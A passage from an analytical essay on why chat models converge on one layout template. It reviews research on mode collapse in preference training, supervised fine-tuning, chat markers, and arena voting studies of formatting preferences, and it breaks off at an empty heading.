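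The paper's own experiment shows similar repetition. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model, trained with DPO on a public set of human preferences, generated 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often reused the same doctor's name and the same family relationship, and both sample stories in the paper are about a Dr Amelia and her father. Raters probably didn't care whether the doctor was called Amelia. Training may have amplified a tiny accidental preference, or the model may have inherited the name from its reference model. The formula allows for both, and the stories don't show which happened.

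Amplifying the majority can be the right thing to do. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree about 37 percent of the comparisons in that dataset and that much of the disagreement is probably random error. If raters are trying to identify the correct answer and sometimes slip, following the majority is better than reproducing their mistakes as often as they make them. But when raters choose between two forms of letter, the minority isn't wrong. The two cases are indistinguishable in the scorer's data because both appear as the same split.

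Actual training can also stop well short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real users' requests with an ordinary reward model, then tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so this isn't a detectable fall. Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, but the answers were still far from collapsing to a single peak.

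### How common forms become commoner

The optimum keeps equally good forms in their old proportions, but training runs often don't. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most runs it was 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula can explain a lasting preference for 1, but not the runs that apparently settled on 2, so the result must depend on the course of training as well as on the optimum.

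Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, identify two biases in how training treats correct answers to a problem. The first is selection bias: an answer that is more probable at the start is more likely to gain probability, because training can reward only the answers that the model generates. The second is reinforcement bias: they prove that if training finds every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to its starting probability.

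An invented example shows that selection reduces variety more than reinforcement bias does. A model solves a problem correctly in one form 8 percent of the time and in another form 0.5 percent of the time, and its other answers are wrong. In 16 attempts, the common form has a 74 percent chance of appearing at least once, and the rare form has an 8 percent chance. If both appear and both earn a reward of 1, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives them 94 percent and 6 percent, the same 16-to-1 ratio as before. If only the common form appears, the rare form's share falls to about three in a million. Reinforcement bias widens the absolute gap between the two forms but doesn't change their ratio, so the rare form almost disappears only when sampling misses it. Real training keeps drawing new samples, which gives the rare form more chances to appear, but each chance is smaller than the last.

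*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds a feedback loop that doesn't depend on missed samples at all. It treats each possible outcome as a separate option with its own adjustable weight, and follows what happens when training increases the average reward in very small steps. For any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

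where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage. As long as the model still makes mistakes, that advantage is positive, so the more common outcome gets the larger boost, becomes more common still, and gets an even larger boost next time.

The effect can be large even when two correct forms always receive the same score. If they start at 20 percent and 10 percent, and wrong answers make up the rest, these equations give a ratio of 5 to 1 between the two forms once wrong answers have fallen to 10 percent. The ratio rises to 14 to 1 when wrong answers reach 1 percent, and 43 to 1 at 0.1 percent.

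The paper overstates its result by calling collapse inevitable whatever the algorithm or penalty. If every outcome earns the same reward from the start, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example above, the drift slows as the mistakes disappear, so the ratio doesn't grow exponentially, contrary to the paper's claim. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its reference value, but the equation leaves out this effect. The loop also depends on the update rule. A natural-gradient step, which corrects for how strongly each adjustment changes the probabilities, would leave the ratio between equally good outcomes unchanged.

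Still, the paper's experiments show that training can, in practice, collapse onto one of several equally rewarded options. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks, GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers within a group, put most of its probability on one peak, even with an entropy bonus.

### A scorer that checks only the final answer

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) come close to directly testing whether a scorer that favours no format can still produce a single one. They pretrained small models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, from scratch on open data, so they knew exactly which formats each model had seen. The training data combined general mathematical text with up to three collections of solved problems, each in its own format. In TinyGSM, each solution is a Python function. OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code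 but marks it off with special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

The 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to Python functions during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its single-attempt accuracy rose fastest. By the end of training, however, it solved slightly fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each, which suggests that it had lost some useful alternatives.

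The KL penalty made little difference unless it was fairly strong. With PPO, removing it gave much the same result as the default strength of 0.001. At 0.01, Python functions still dominated, but the model kept writing some solutions in ordinary language, and single-attempt accuracy was about the same. With GRPO, the model converged on Python functions even at 0.01.

The format that came to dominate was not always the most common or the most accurate one at the start. One small model began with tagged code in 62 percent of its solutions and Python functions in 28 percent, but Python functions came to dominate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of tagged code in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but tagged code came to dominate, even though the model's Python functions were more accurate at the start. This model ended up less accurate than the first one.

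Model size also changed the outcome. The 1-billion-parameter model that had seen all three formats moved towards ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than its Python functions. The model still ended up more accurate than the small model with the same pretraining. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at solving problems in ordinary language, while the small one relied on simpler code. So a format that starts out more common and more accurate doesn't always become dominant, and the feedback loop alone can't predict which format will.

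This experiment doesn't fully separate maximisation from a preference between forms. If a model is right more often when it writes Python, Python earns a higher average score even though the scorer ignores format. This advantage comes from the model's abilities, but training amplifies it just as it would amplify a scorer's preference for Python. Headings and bullets could spread for the same reason if they helped a model organise a correct answer.

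A smaller result is harder to explain by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues pretrained another model only on TinyGSM, whose functions begin by restating the problem in quotation marks. The model mixed single and double marks before reinforcement learning, but consistently used one kind afterwards. Both kinds work equally well in Python, so a correctness check doesn't favour either.

Convergence was much weaker under expert iteration. The researchers generated 64 solutions to each problem and fine-tuned the original model on the distinct correct ones. They then repeated the process with solutions from the newly trained model, but restarted training from the original each time. The preference for one format grew only slightly, and accuracy was lower than with PPO. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the restarts are the reason. That fits the feedback loop, because each restart discards the lead a format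 has gained in the model's weights, and only the new examples carry it forward.

### The same problem in adversarial networks

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* notes that mode collapse was a familiar problem in generative adversarial networks before it became one in reinforcement learning. These systems train two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images of handwritten digits, and a discriminator classifies each sample as real or generated. If the generator produces only realistic sevens, a discriminator that sees one image at a time cannot detect that the other nine digits are missing, because each seven looks real.

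An early remedy, minibatch discrimination, gave the discriminator a measure of each sample's similarity to the others in its batch. The discriminator could then classify a batch full of sevens as probably fake, even if every seven was perfect.

A reward model or LLM judge that grades one letter at a time has the same limitation, since it can't detect that the previous thousand letters had the same headings. A discriminator keeps learning, so it can eventually give sevens lower scores when it sees too many of them. A reward model is worse in this respect because it usually stays fixed while the chat model trains against it, so a form that earns a bonus keeps earning it however often the chat model uses it.

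Scoring batches of answers to a single prompt would have the same limit as the usual measures of variety. To detect template homogenisation, the scorer would need batches that mix different kinds of prompts, and a standard for how much the answers should differ in form.

### From one prompt to many genres

Nearly all of this evidence concerns variety among answers to the same prompt. Maximising a fair score should not, on its own, make different genres alike, and neither should typicality bias. Instructions would converge on headings, letters on plain paragraphs and stories on continuous prose.

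If the scorer had the same preference on every prompt, the genres would converge, as they did with the constant style bonus in the earlier calculations. The scorer's preference would determine which form spreads, and maximisation would determine how far. The evidence for amplification therefore also supports the explanation that the scorer is the cause.

Shared weights could also make genres converge, even if the judge doesn't prefer the same style in all of them. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes headings more likely in instructions may also make them more likely in letters. If most training prompts ask for explanations, the form that scores best there could spread to genres where it never scored higher. The formula for the optimum rules this out because it describes a model that can fit every prompt exactly.

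*Echo Chamber* offers some support for spread through shared weights. One format took over across the whole test set, which contained questions the model had not trained on. If each problem had collapsed separately, different problems could have ended up with different formats. But these were all grade-school maths problems, and the winning format may have had the same accuracy advantage on most of them. The result shows that a form can spread between problems within a genre, but spreading from a manual to a letter of condolence would be a much larger step.

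None of these experiments shows that a fair scorer makes different genres converge. Kirk and colleagues found a loss of variety across inputs, but their training used human feedback, which may itself favour certain styles. A more direct test would pretrain a small model on letters, news reports and instructions, each in several layouts, and then reward it in one genre only, for something unrelated to layout. If the layout that came to dominate that genre also became more common in the other two, shared weights would be enough to spread it.

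## The case that the template comes from training data and prompts

Training against a scorer starts from a reference model that already has stylistic patterns. The plain starting model in *From Lists to Emojis* used lists in 27 percent of its answers before any reward model had graded one. Some researchers therefore trace much of the sameness to what a model imitates and how people prompt it, before a scorer plays any part. Developers usually teach a model to answer by training it on the answers of a few older models. Users then send it nearly every request in the same chat format, and many of those requests are for explanations.

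### Where the Olmo 3 models lose their variety

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the stage at which variety disappears. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included maths, code, news summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They measured variety by embedding distance, again over 16 answers to each prompt.

The versions form three lines, all from one base model. In the Think line, SFT uses about 2.3 million worked answers from only two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line goes through the same three stages with broader data, including answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The developers made the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

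| Task and line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks, Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| All 15 tasks, Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Stories, Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Stories, Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail), Think | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail), Instruct | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |

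Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened at SFT, when it was only imitating. On average, the Instruct line lost less at SFT and more at DPO, but this varied by task. Its news summaries narrowed mainly at DPO, while its stories and its answers on the other three open-ended tasks narrowed mainly at SFT. So for the kinds of writing where variety matters most, imitation caused most of the loss in both lines.

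The two lines are not a clean comparison, because the Instruct line's SFT began from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. By that point average variety had dropped to 38 percent of the base model's, and the broader data raised it to 62 percent. This is the best evidence in the study that data matter, since the same training method reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with another, though Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. The gain didn't last, and the lines finished at 38 and 34 percent. The choice of data therefore affected when variety was lost much more than how much was lost.

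The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, but that isn't enough to rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of the template.

None of the six models was trained with a reward for creative writing, and their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, so training put little pressure on them to write fewer kinds of stories. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six kept only about half of the variety. In *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning that also started from a base model settled on one format. The 93 percent figure therefore doesn't show what training with a scorer that favours headings would do.

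Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think models' written reasoning to see whether reasoning first was limiting the variety of the final answers. They report that variety did not recover on any task, but in their figures for summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, winning 12.5 percent of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38 percent, so some of the new variety may be error. On stories, the distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, against 0.540 for the base model, which fits their conclusion that the loss of variety is in the weights.

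### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

Training can reduce variety by removing wrong answers, which is harmless, or by removing good alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring embedding distance over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the distance over all answers fell by 0.094 between the base model and the final Instruct model (from 0.172 to 0.078). Among correct answers it fell by 0.061 (from 0.135 to 0.074). Nearly two thirds of the loss therefore remains after discarding the errors, and reflects less variety among correct answers.

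The share of the loss that comes from real narrowing depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 57 to 64 percent in maths, and at less than 10 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the base model mostly got wrong. On IFEval, where answers must meet stated conditions such as a required format, the figure was 83 percent. Writing is probably more like IFEval than HumanEval, because many different texts can satisfy one request.

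Stories can't be split the same way because they have no correct answer. The final models wrote better but less varied stories than the base model, and both changes had mostly happened by the end of SFT. At that stage the Think model already won 96.8 percent of comparisons, and its 16 stories counted as only 2.9 effective stories. The teachers may have written better stories within a narrow range. But the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may also have favoured prose like its own family's, since some of the Instruct line's examples came from GPT-4.1.

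According to the study, most of the mode collapse in open-ended writing occurs during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The study compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether headings and bullets also spread across genres at that stage.

### Models that are always asked to explain

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) counted 24 features of style, including headings, lists, punctuation and stock phrases, in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models. It divided each feature's rate in a model's output by its rate in a sample of 100,000 documents from the Pile or Dolma, two large public training collections. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both.

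The average ratio was 169 for headings, 31 for bullets, 19 for numbered lists and 50 for the phrase "in conclusion". Semicolons appeared at about a thirtieth of their usual rate.

One model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, accounts for most of the average ratio for headings. Its ratio was about 2,097, while the other twelve models averaged about 8. Its baseline was Dolma, whose sample has roughly one heading for every 800 in the Pile's. Measured against the Pile, the model's ratio would be about 2.6. Headings are still more common in the models' output than in the collections, but by much less than the average ratio.

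Mahapatra explains the excess by context shift: a training collection contains all kinds of documents, whereas people mostly ask a deployed model for exposition. This shift could produce a large excess without any scorer. Suppose 5 percent of documents are explanatory, and that 40 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest have headings. About 3 percent of the collection then has headings. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly and receives only requests for explanations will use headings in 40 percent of its answers, nearly 14 times the overall rate.

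The second part of the account is that structure reinforces itself. A bullet makes another bullet likely, whereas a semicolon has little influence on what follows. If a model starts a list at 2 percent of line breaks and continues an existing list 95 percent of the time, list items make up 29 percent of its lines in the long run. If it continues lists 99 percent of the time, that share rises to 67 percent. Mahapatra presents this mechanism as consistent with the results but does not test whether it causes them.

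A difference in genre probably inflates the ratios. All fifteen prompts ask for exposition, such as an analysis of remote work or a discussion of gene editing, but the study compares the resulting essays with collections that also contain fiction, code and conversation. Human essays on the same fifteen topics would be a fairer baseline.

It is less clear that context shift is enough to produce the template. Mahapatra also trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch on part of the Pile and gave it the same prompts. The model used no headings and used bullets at 0.3 percent of the Pile's rate, though numbered lists were somewhat more common than in the Pile. If an explanatory context alone were enough to produce the template, this model should have produced it too. A model this small may not recognise what kind of text a prompt calls for, so the result is a reason for caution about the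 explanation but does not refute it.

Context shift also doesn't explain the condolence letter. The perfect imitator in the example would use headings in 40 percent of its explanations and 1 percent of everything else, so its letters would rarely have headings. For letters to follow the template, something has to make the model treat a request for a letter as a request for an explanation.

### The claim that alignment adds nothing

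Mahapatra goes further and argues that alignment training, meaning instruction tuning and learning from human feedback, neither causes nor worsens the distortion. If that were right, the scorer would not help explain the template. The claim rests on a comparison of four base models with their tuned versions, which found no significant difference in any pair.

| Pair | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
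|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |

The mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. OLMo's rose thirteenfold, with a p-value of 0.26, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if tuning had no effect. This leaves open whether tuning affected OLMo's ratio. Since the test can't distinguish a thirteenfold rise from chance, it is also too weak to rule out a doubling.

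The weakness comes partly from averaging 24 ratios of very different sizes. Headings contribute about 87 of the 104.6 points in OLMo's tuned average, so the comparison depends heavily on one feature with a baseline near zero. The Mistral pair is also mismatched, because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

The evidence still supports a smaller claim, that a model can overuse these features before instruction tuning. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already had a mean ratio of 12.4, though tuning may add a good deal to the overuse.

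### How chat markers narrow the answers

Chat systems wrap each request in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Developers call these markers a chat template, which is unrelated to headings and bullets. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the markers to test whether the markers reduce variety. The nine tasks covered common-sense questions, stories, and open requests for news, travel tips and books.

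Variety was higher without the markers in 41 of the 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved stories. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the markers raised embedding distance on one set of story prompts from 0.33 to 0.42. When asked 1,024 times for a random news item, a model wrote overwhelmingly about science with the markers, but also covered sport, health and politics without them. Yun and colleagues also found that the news items varied more in length and number of sentences without the markers, which is the closest their study comes to measuring layout.

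The exact symbols made little difference. Variety stayed low when the markers were replaced with meaningless substitutes or with the plain words "user" and "assistant". The models seem to have learned to produce a certain kind of text wherever the prompt resembles an assistant's turn.

Removing the markers can also make a model worse at its task, and some of the extra variety may come from that. When Yun and colleagues left the markers out for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39 to 24 percent. They therefore trained another copy on the same examples without markers. It scored 44 percent, and its embedding distance on the longer story prompts was 0.53, against 0.42 for the copy with markers. On two sets of shorter stories the gain was slight (0.36 to 0.40 in one, 0.38 to 0.39 in the other). Since the examples were identical, the markers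 themselves must have some effect, though its size varied across the sets of stories.

The markers could explain what context shift doesn't. If most of the assistant turns in the training data are explanations, the marker that opens the assistant's turn may lead the model to write an explanation even when the user wants a letter. This is a conjecture, because Yun and colleagues didn't count headings or bullets.

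### Data that earlier scorers shaped

The main objection to this argument is that the training data themselves depend on scorers. DeepSeek trained R1, one of the Think line's two teachers, by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback. A student model that imitates such teachers can learn the style a scorer rewards even if that scorer never scores the student's output.

The formula for the optimum shows how the two rounds of training combine. In the earlier example, a mild 60-to-40 preference raises the template's share of condolence letters from 2 to 54 percent at β = 0.1. A student that perfectly imitates a teacher trained this way starts at 54 percent. Training the student at β = 0.1 against a scorer with the same preference then raises the share to 99 percent, as would a single round at β = 0.05. A researcher who measured only the student would attribute 52 points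 of the 97-point rise to data, although training against a scorer caused all of it.

This weakens the Olmo 3 study's evidence about causes. If the SFT examples are narrow, we still need to explain why the teachers wrote so narrowly. Part of the explanation may not involve a scorer. Yun and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2024) showing that SFT rewards a model only for the answer given in the training example, not for other good answers.

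The evidence that models inherit the template is mostly indirect. The clearest case is the Instruct line, whose DPO data include pairs in which a GPT model chose the better response. If that model preferred bold text, as GPT-4 Turbo did in *From Lists to Emojis*, those pairs would have favoured bold text too. Karouzos and colleagues did not check the pairs for formatting.

Even a base model may have learned from an assistant's writing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes a late stage of pretraining on long scientific papers. The developers inserted passages written by an earlier chat model, OLMo 2 Instruct, into some of these papers. The passages took twelve forms, including summaries, flashcards, encyclopaedia entries and explainers in the style of a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Papers with such passages supplied about 12 percent of the text in that stage for the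 7-billion-parameter model, though the passages were only part of each paper. This exposure can't have narrowed the base model much, since its stories were still far more varied than those of the versions trained further.

Other base models may show traces of the same thing. Mahapatra found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" at 178 times the rate in the Pile, a text collection from 2020, before chat assistants were common. Meta trained the model on later data, which may have included assistants' prose. But the phrase is so rare in the Pile that a few uses produce a huge ratio, and the fifteen essay prompts encourage its use.

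Yun and colleagues compared five models with chat markers, and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version from before preference training, produced the most varied output on all nine tasks. Its embedding distance on the longer story prompts was 0.52, while the other four ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. That gap is larger than the effect of removing the markers from any one model. This suggests that imitation alone can leave a good deal of variety, but the five models also differ in their data and their developers.

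A direct test would train two copies of one student on answers to the same prompts. The first copy would learn from answers a teacher wrote before its preference training, and the second from answers the same teacher wrote afterwards. If only the second copy wrote letters with headings, the template would have come from the teacher's scorer. If both copies did, it would have come from the text and prompts the teacher first learned from.

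## The case that readers want the shared format, and how far it holds

Readers may want the template, although the explanations so far treat it as something they never asked for. If most people find answers with headings and lists easier to use, a scorer that rewards the template has measured their preference correctly.

### Why a shared format could help readers

Headings and lists help people who scan a text instead of reading it all. Someone descaling a kettle can find how much vinegar to use in a numbered list without reading the other steps. Educational psychologists call this signalling, which means using cues that highlight important material or show how it is organised without adding content. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues (2018) of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, signalling helped people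 remember teaching material and apply it to new problems, and they reported less mental effort.

A format may become more useful when many texts share it. Readers who have learned that the bold phrase gives the point of each bullet can use that knowledge in the next answer, whatever its subject. The effort this saves would be an argument for using one format everywhere.

The case that readers want the shared format is mostly an interpretation of votes, since none of the work discussed here argues outright that readers want one template for every kind of text. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* comes fairly close, arguing that style now shifts the rankings on Chatbot Arena "depending on what people like". Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the group that ran it, expressed a similar view in *Does style matter?*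 (2024). It found that style had a strong effect and considered this natural, since people care about how an answer is written as well as what it says.

### How style control works

Arenas rank models with the Bradley-Terry formula. A logistic regression predicts each vote from the two models that wrote the answers, and gives each model a strength. Style control adds terms for the form of the answers:

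log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (γ × difference in a style feature)

Each difference is standardised, so γ is the change in log-odds when A has one standard deviation more of the feature than B. γ is in effect a style bonus estimated from human votes, and a model's strength is the part of its vote record that the style terms don't explain.

Suppose two models write equally good content, but one typically uses more bold text, by one standard deviation, which raises its odds of winning by 19 percent. It wins 54 percent of their matches, and an ordinary ranking puts it about 30 points ahead, on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds. With style control, the regression assigns that difference to the bold term, and the models tie. It can separate the effect of bold from the effect of the model because a model's use of bold varies from answer to answer.

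LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold and lists. Length mattered most, raising the odds of winning by about 28 percent per standard deviation, while each of the others raised them by 2 or 3 percent. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Other arenas have adopted similar controls, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

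### What won votes in the French arena

Zilinskas and colleagues applied the method to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their main regression covers 137,113 votes on French conversations between 116 models, excluding ties. It predicts the winner from the identity of the two models and the differences in five formatting features, counted in the text that was visible when the user voted. They also fitted each feature alone, and then added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

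| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

(The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available.)

Answers with lists also tend to have bold text, headers and more words, so a regression on lists alone may attribute votes to lists that were due to the other features. With all the features included, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero, while bold remains clearly associated with votes throughout. Varied vocabulary was measured within runs of 50 words so that length has little influence. In the full regression, it had a stronger association than bold, at +16.8 percent, so voters were responding to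 the wording as well as the layout.

Controlling for formatting made a statistically significant difference to the ratings of 87 of the 116 models, but there were enough votes to detect even small changes, and the ratings before and after correlate at 0.985. A few models moved a long way in the ranking, with Mistral Medium 2508 falling from second to 15th and GPT-5.3 rising from 45th to 27th. GPT-5.3 moved much further in Compar:IA's live ranking, which uses different data and also controls for length. In July 2026, it was 47th there without style control and first with it.

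Even if the 19 percent for bold reflects a real but mild preference, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the bolder form by about 5.7, so readers could get far more bold than they want.

### Why votes don't separate taste from usefulness

Voters may like how bold text looks, or they may find it easier to read. Or models may use more bold when they have better content to organise. In that case, the regression attributes to formatting votes that were due to content, and style control removes real quality from the ranking.

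Including the models' identities in the full regression reduces this problem. Without them, the association with bold was +29.1 percent instead of +11.0, which means much of the raw pattern came from models that use a lot of bold and also win more often. But including identities removes only stable differences between models, so it can't correct for a model that adds headings when it has a good answer and writes two plain sentences when it doesn't.

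If formatting only distracted voters, controlling for it should make the ranking agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement. Across 38 models, controlling for formatting lowered the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from 0.717 to 0.703. The ranking's correlations with the six other benchmarks they compared also fell slightly. All these changes are within sampling error, and a test of ability doesn't measure whether an answer is easy to read, so the comparison can't settle whether formatting only distracts voters.

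A randomised experiment that showed people the same content in two layouts would separate the effect of layout from that of content, but it would only show which layout people vote for. To find out whether the layout is useful, researchers would also have to measure, for example, how quickly readers find a fact or how much they remember. The signalling studies measured learning, but their participants were studying teaching material, not choosing between a chatbot's answers.

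### When only the format changes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, comparing reward models with people on five features of style. For structure, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer to be more structured. It then rewrote the structured version to remove the structure, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. (For this last step, the appendix prints an instruction for removing flattery, presumably a copying error.) Three paid participants judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, then scored the same pairs.

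Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 percent of pairs, but for structure they differed on only about 13 to 15 percent. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose length and jargon much less often than the reward models did. They preferred the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, against 60.1 percent for the reward models, and the version with more jargon in 20.9 percent, against 47.5 percent.

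This is the best evidence that readers want the format. The participants rejected padding and jargon but welcomed lists, so they weren't simply choosing whatever looked more elaborate. The result also suggests that length may have a strong effect in Chatbot Arena because longer answers contain more content, not because readers like more words. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models to penalise added structure, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, although a change of that size could be chance.

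The result applies to a narrow kind of text. Every question in the structure test was a single sentence from Chatbot Arena that ended in a question mark, and lists work well for short factual questions. The instructions also asked participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", so they may have given formatting more weight than they would when reading for themselves.

A smaller human check in *Judging the Judges* found a much weaker preference. Two people, one of them the paper's author, read 30 pairs of answers and chose the version they would rather read and use. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold) and the other was in plain prose. One reader chose markdown in 63 percent of pairs and the other in 50 percent, an average of 57 percent.

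| Who chose | Share choosing markdown | Difference from people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +27 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −3 |

The paper puts the margin of error on the 57 percent at about 13 points, because it has only 60 human verdicts. The judges' shares are also uncertain, since each rests on 30 pairs. Llama's gap could easily be chance, but the gaps for the Gemini models are too large for that. The margin also treats the verdicts as independent, although they came from only two people, who can't represent readers in general. The two agreed on just 53 percent of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random. GPT-4o's match is similarly limited, because it chose markdown about as often as the people did but may have chosen it on different pairs.

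The two experiments differ greatly on how much people like formatting. The 30 pairs came from a set that included maths, coding and creative writing as well as factual questions, and its instructions may have drawn less attention to layout. The smaller check had too few readers to show how much of the difference these features explain.

### What is known about preferences by genre

A preference averaged over many requests can be wrong for the rare ones. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are for explanations, where readers choose the template 60 percent of the time, and the other five are for letters, where they choose it 20 percent of the time. The template then wins 58 percent of all votes. A reward model that fitted this average and ignored genre would give every letter written in the template a bonus of 0.32, even though the votes on letters imply a penalty of 1.39.

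An exploratory part of the Compar:IA study comes closest to a test by genre. Zilinskas and colleagues used French keywords to sort the opening prompts into nine task types, then fitted the formatting regression within each. The table shows five of the types, with an asterisk where the 95 percent interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Headers | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
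| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |

Voters' tastes seem to depend on the task. Code blocks won votes in coding and lost them in writing, and lists were clearly associated with votes only in explanations. But bold and headers won votes in writing too, which supports the idea that readers want them across a fairly wide range of tasks.

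The "writing" category is too broad to show much about what voters want in letters or stories. It probably combines cover letters, essays and emails with fiction, and voters could want headings in an essay and hate them in a story. Nobody has validated the keyword sorting, which put about a third of prompts in "other". The intervals also aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons.

*Judging the Judges* gives a clearer split, but only for LLM judges. It scores a judge's preference as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown. The average over the five judges was 0.76 for factual questions and 0.06 for creative writing. On creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose, at −0.45. Each judge's score on a topic rests on only ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders. Still, the bonus these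 judges give the template evidently varies by topic, contrary to the simplest account of the scorer's taste. If the pattern held up, training a model with GPT-4o as the judge would move its stories away from markdown.

Preferences also depend on who is reading. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on their choices. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, though the researchers liked a wider range of sources. Two of the four LLM judges in the study, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers to the same questions. Specialists may therefore not like what a general audience rewards in an arena.

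None of these studies showed people the same letter, news report or story in two layouts and compared their choices across genres. The template plausibly harms a condolence letter more than a manual, but that assumption still rests on what people know about letters, not on measured preferences.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

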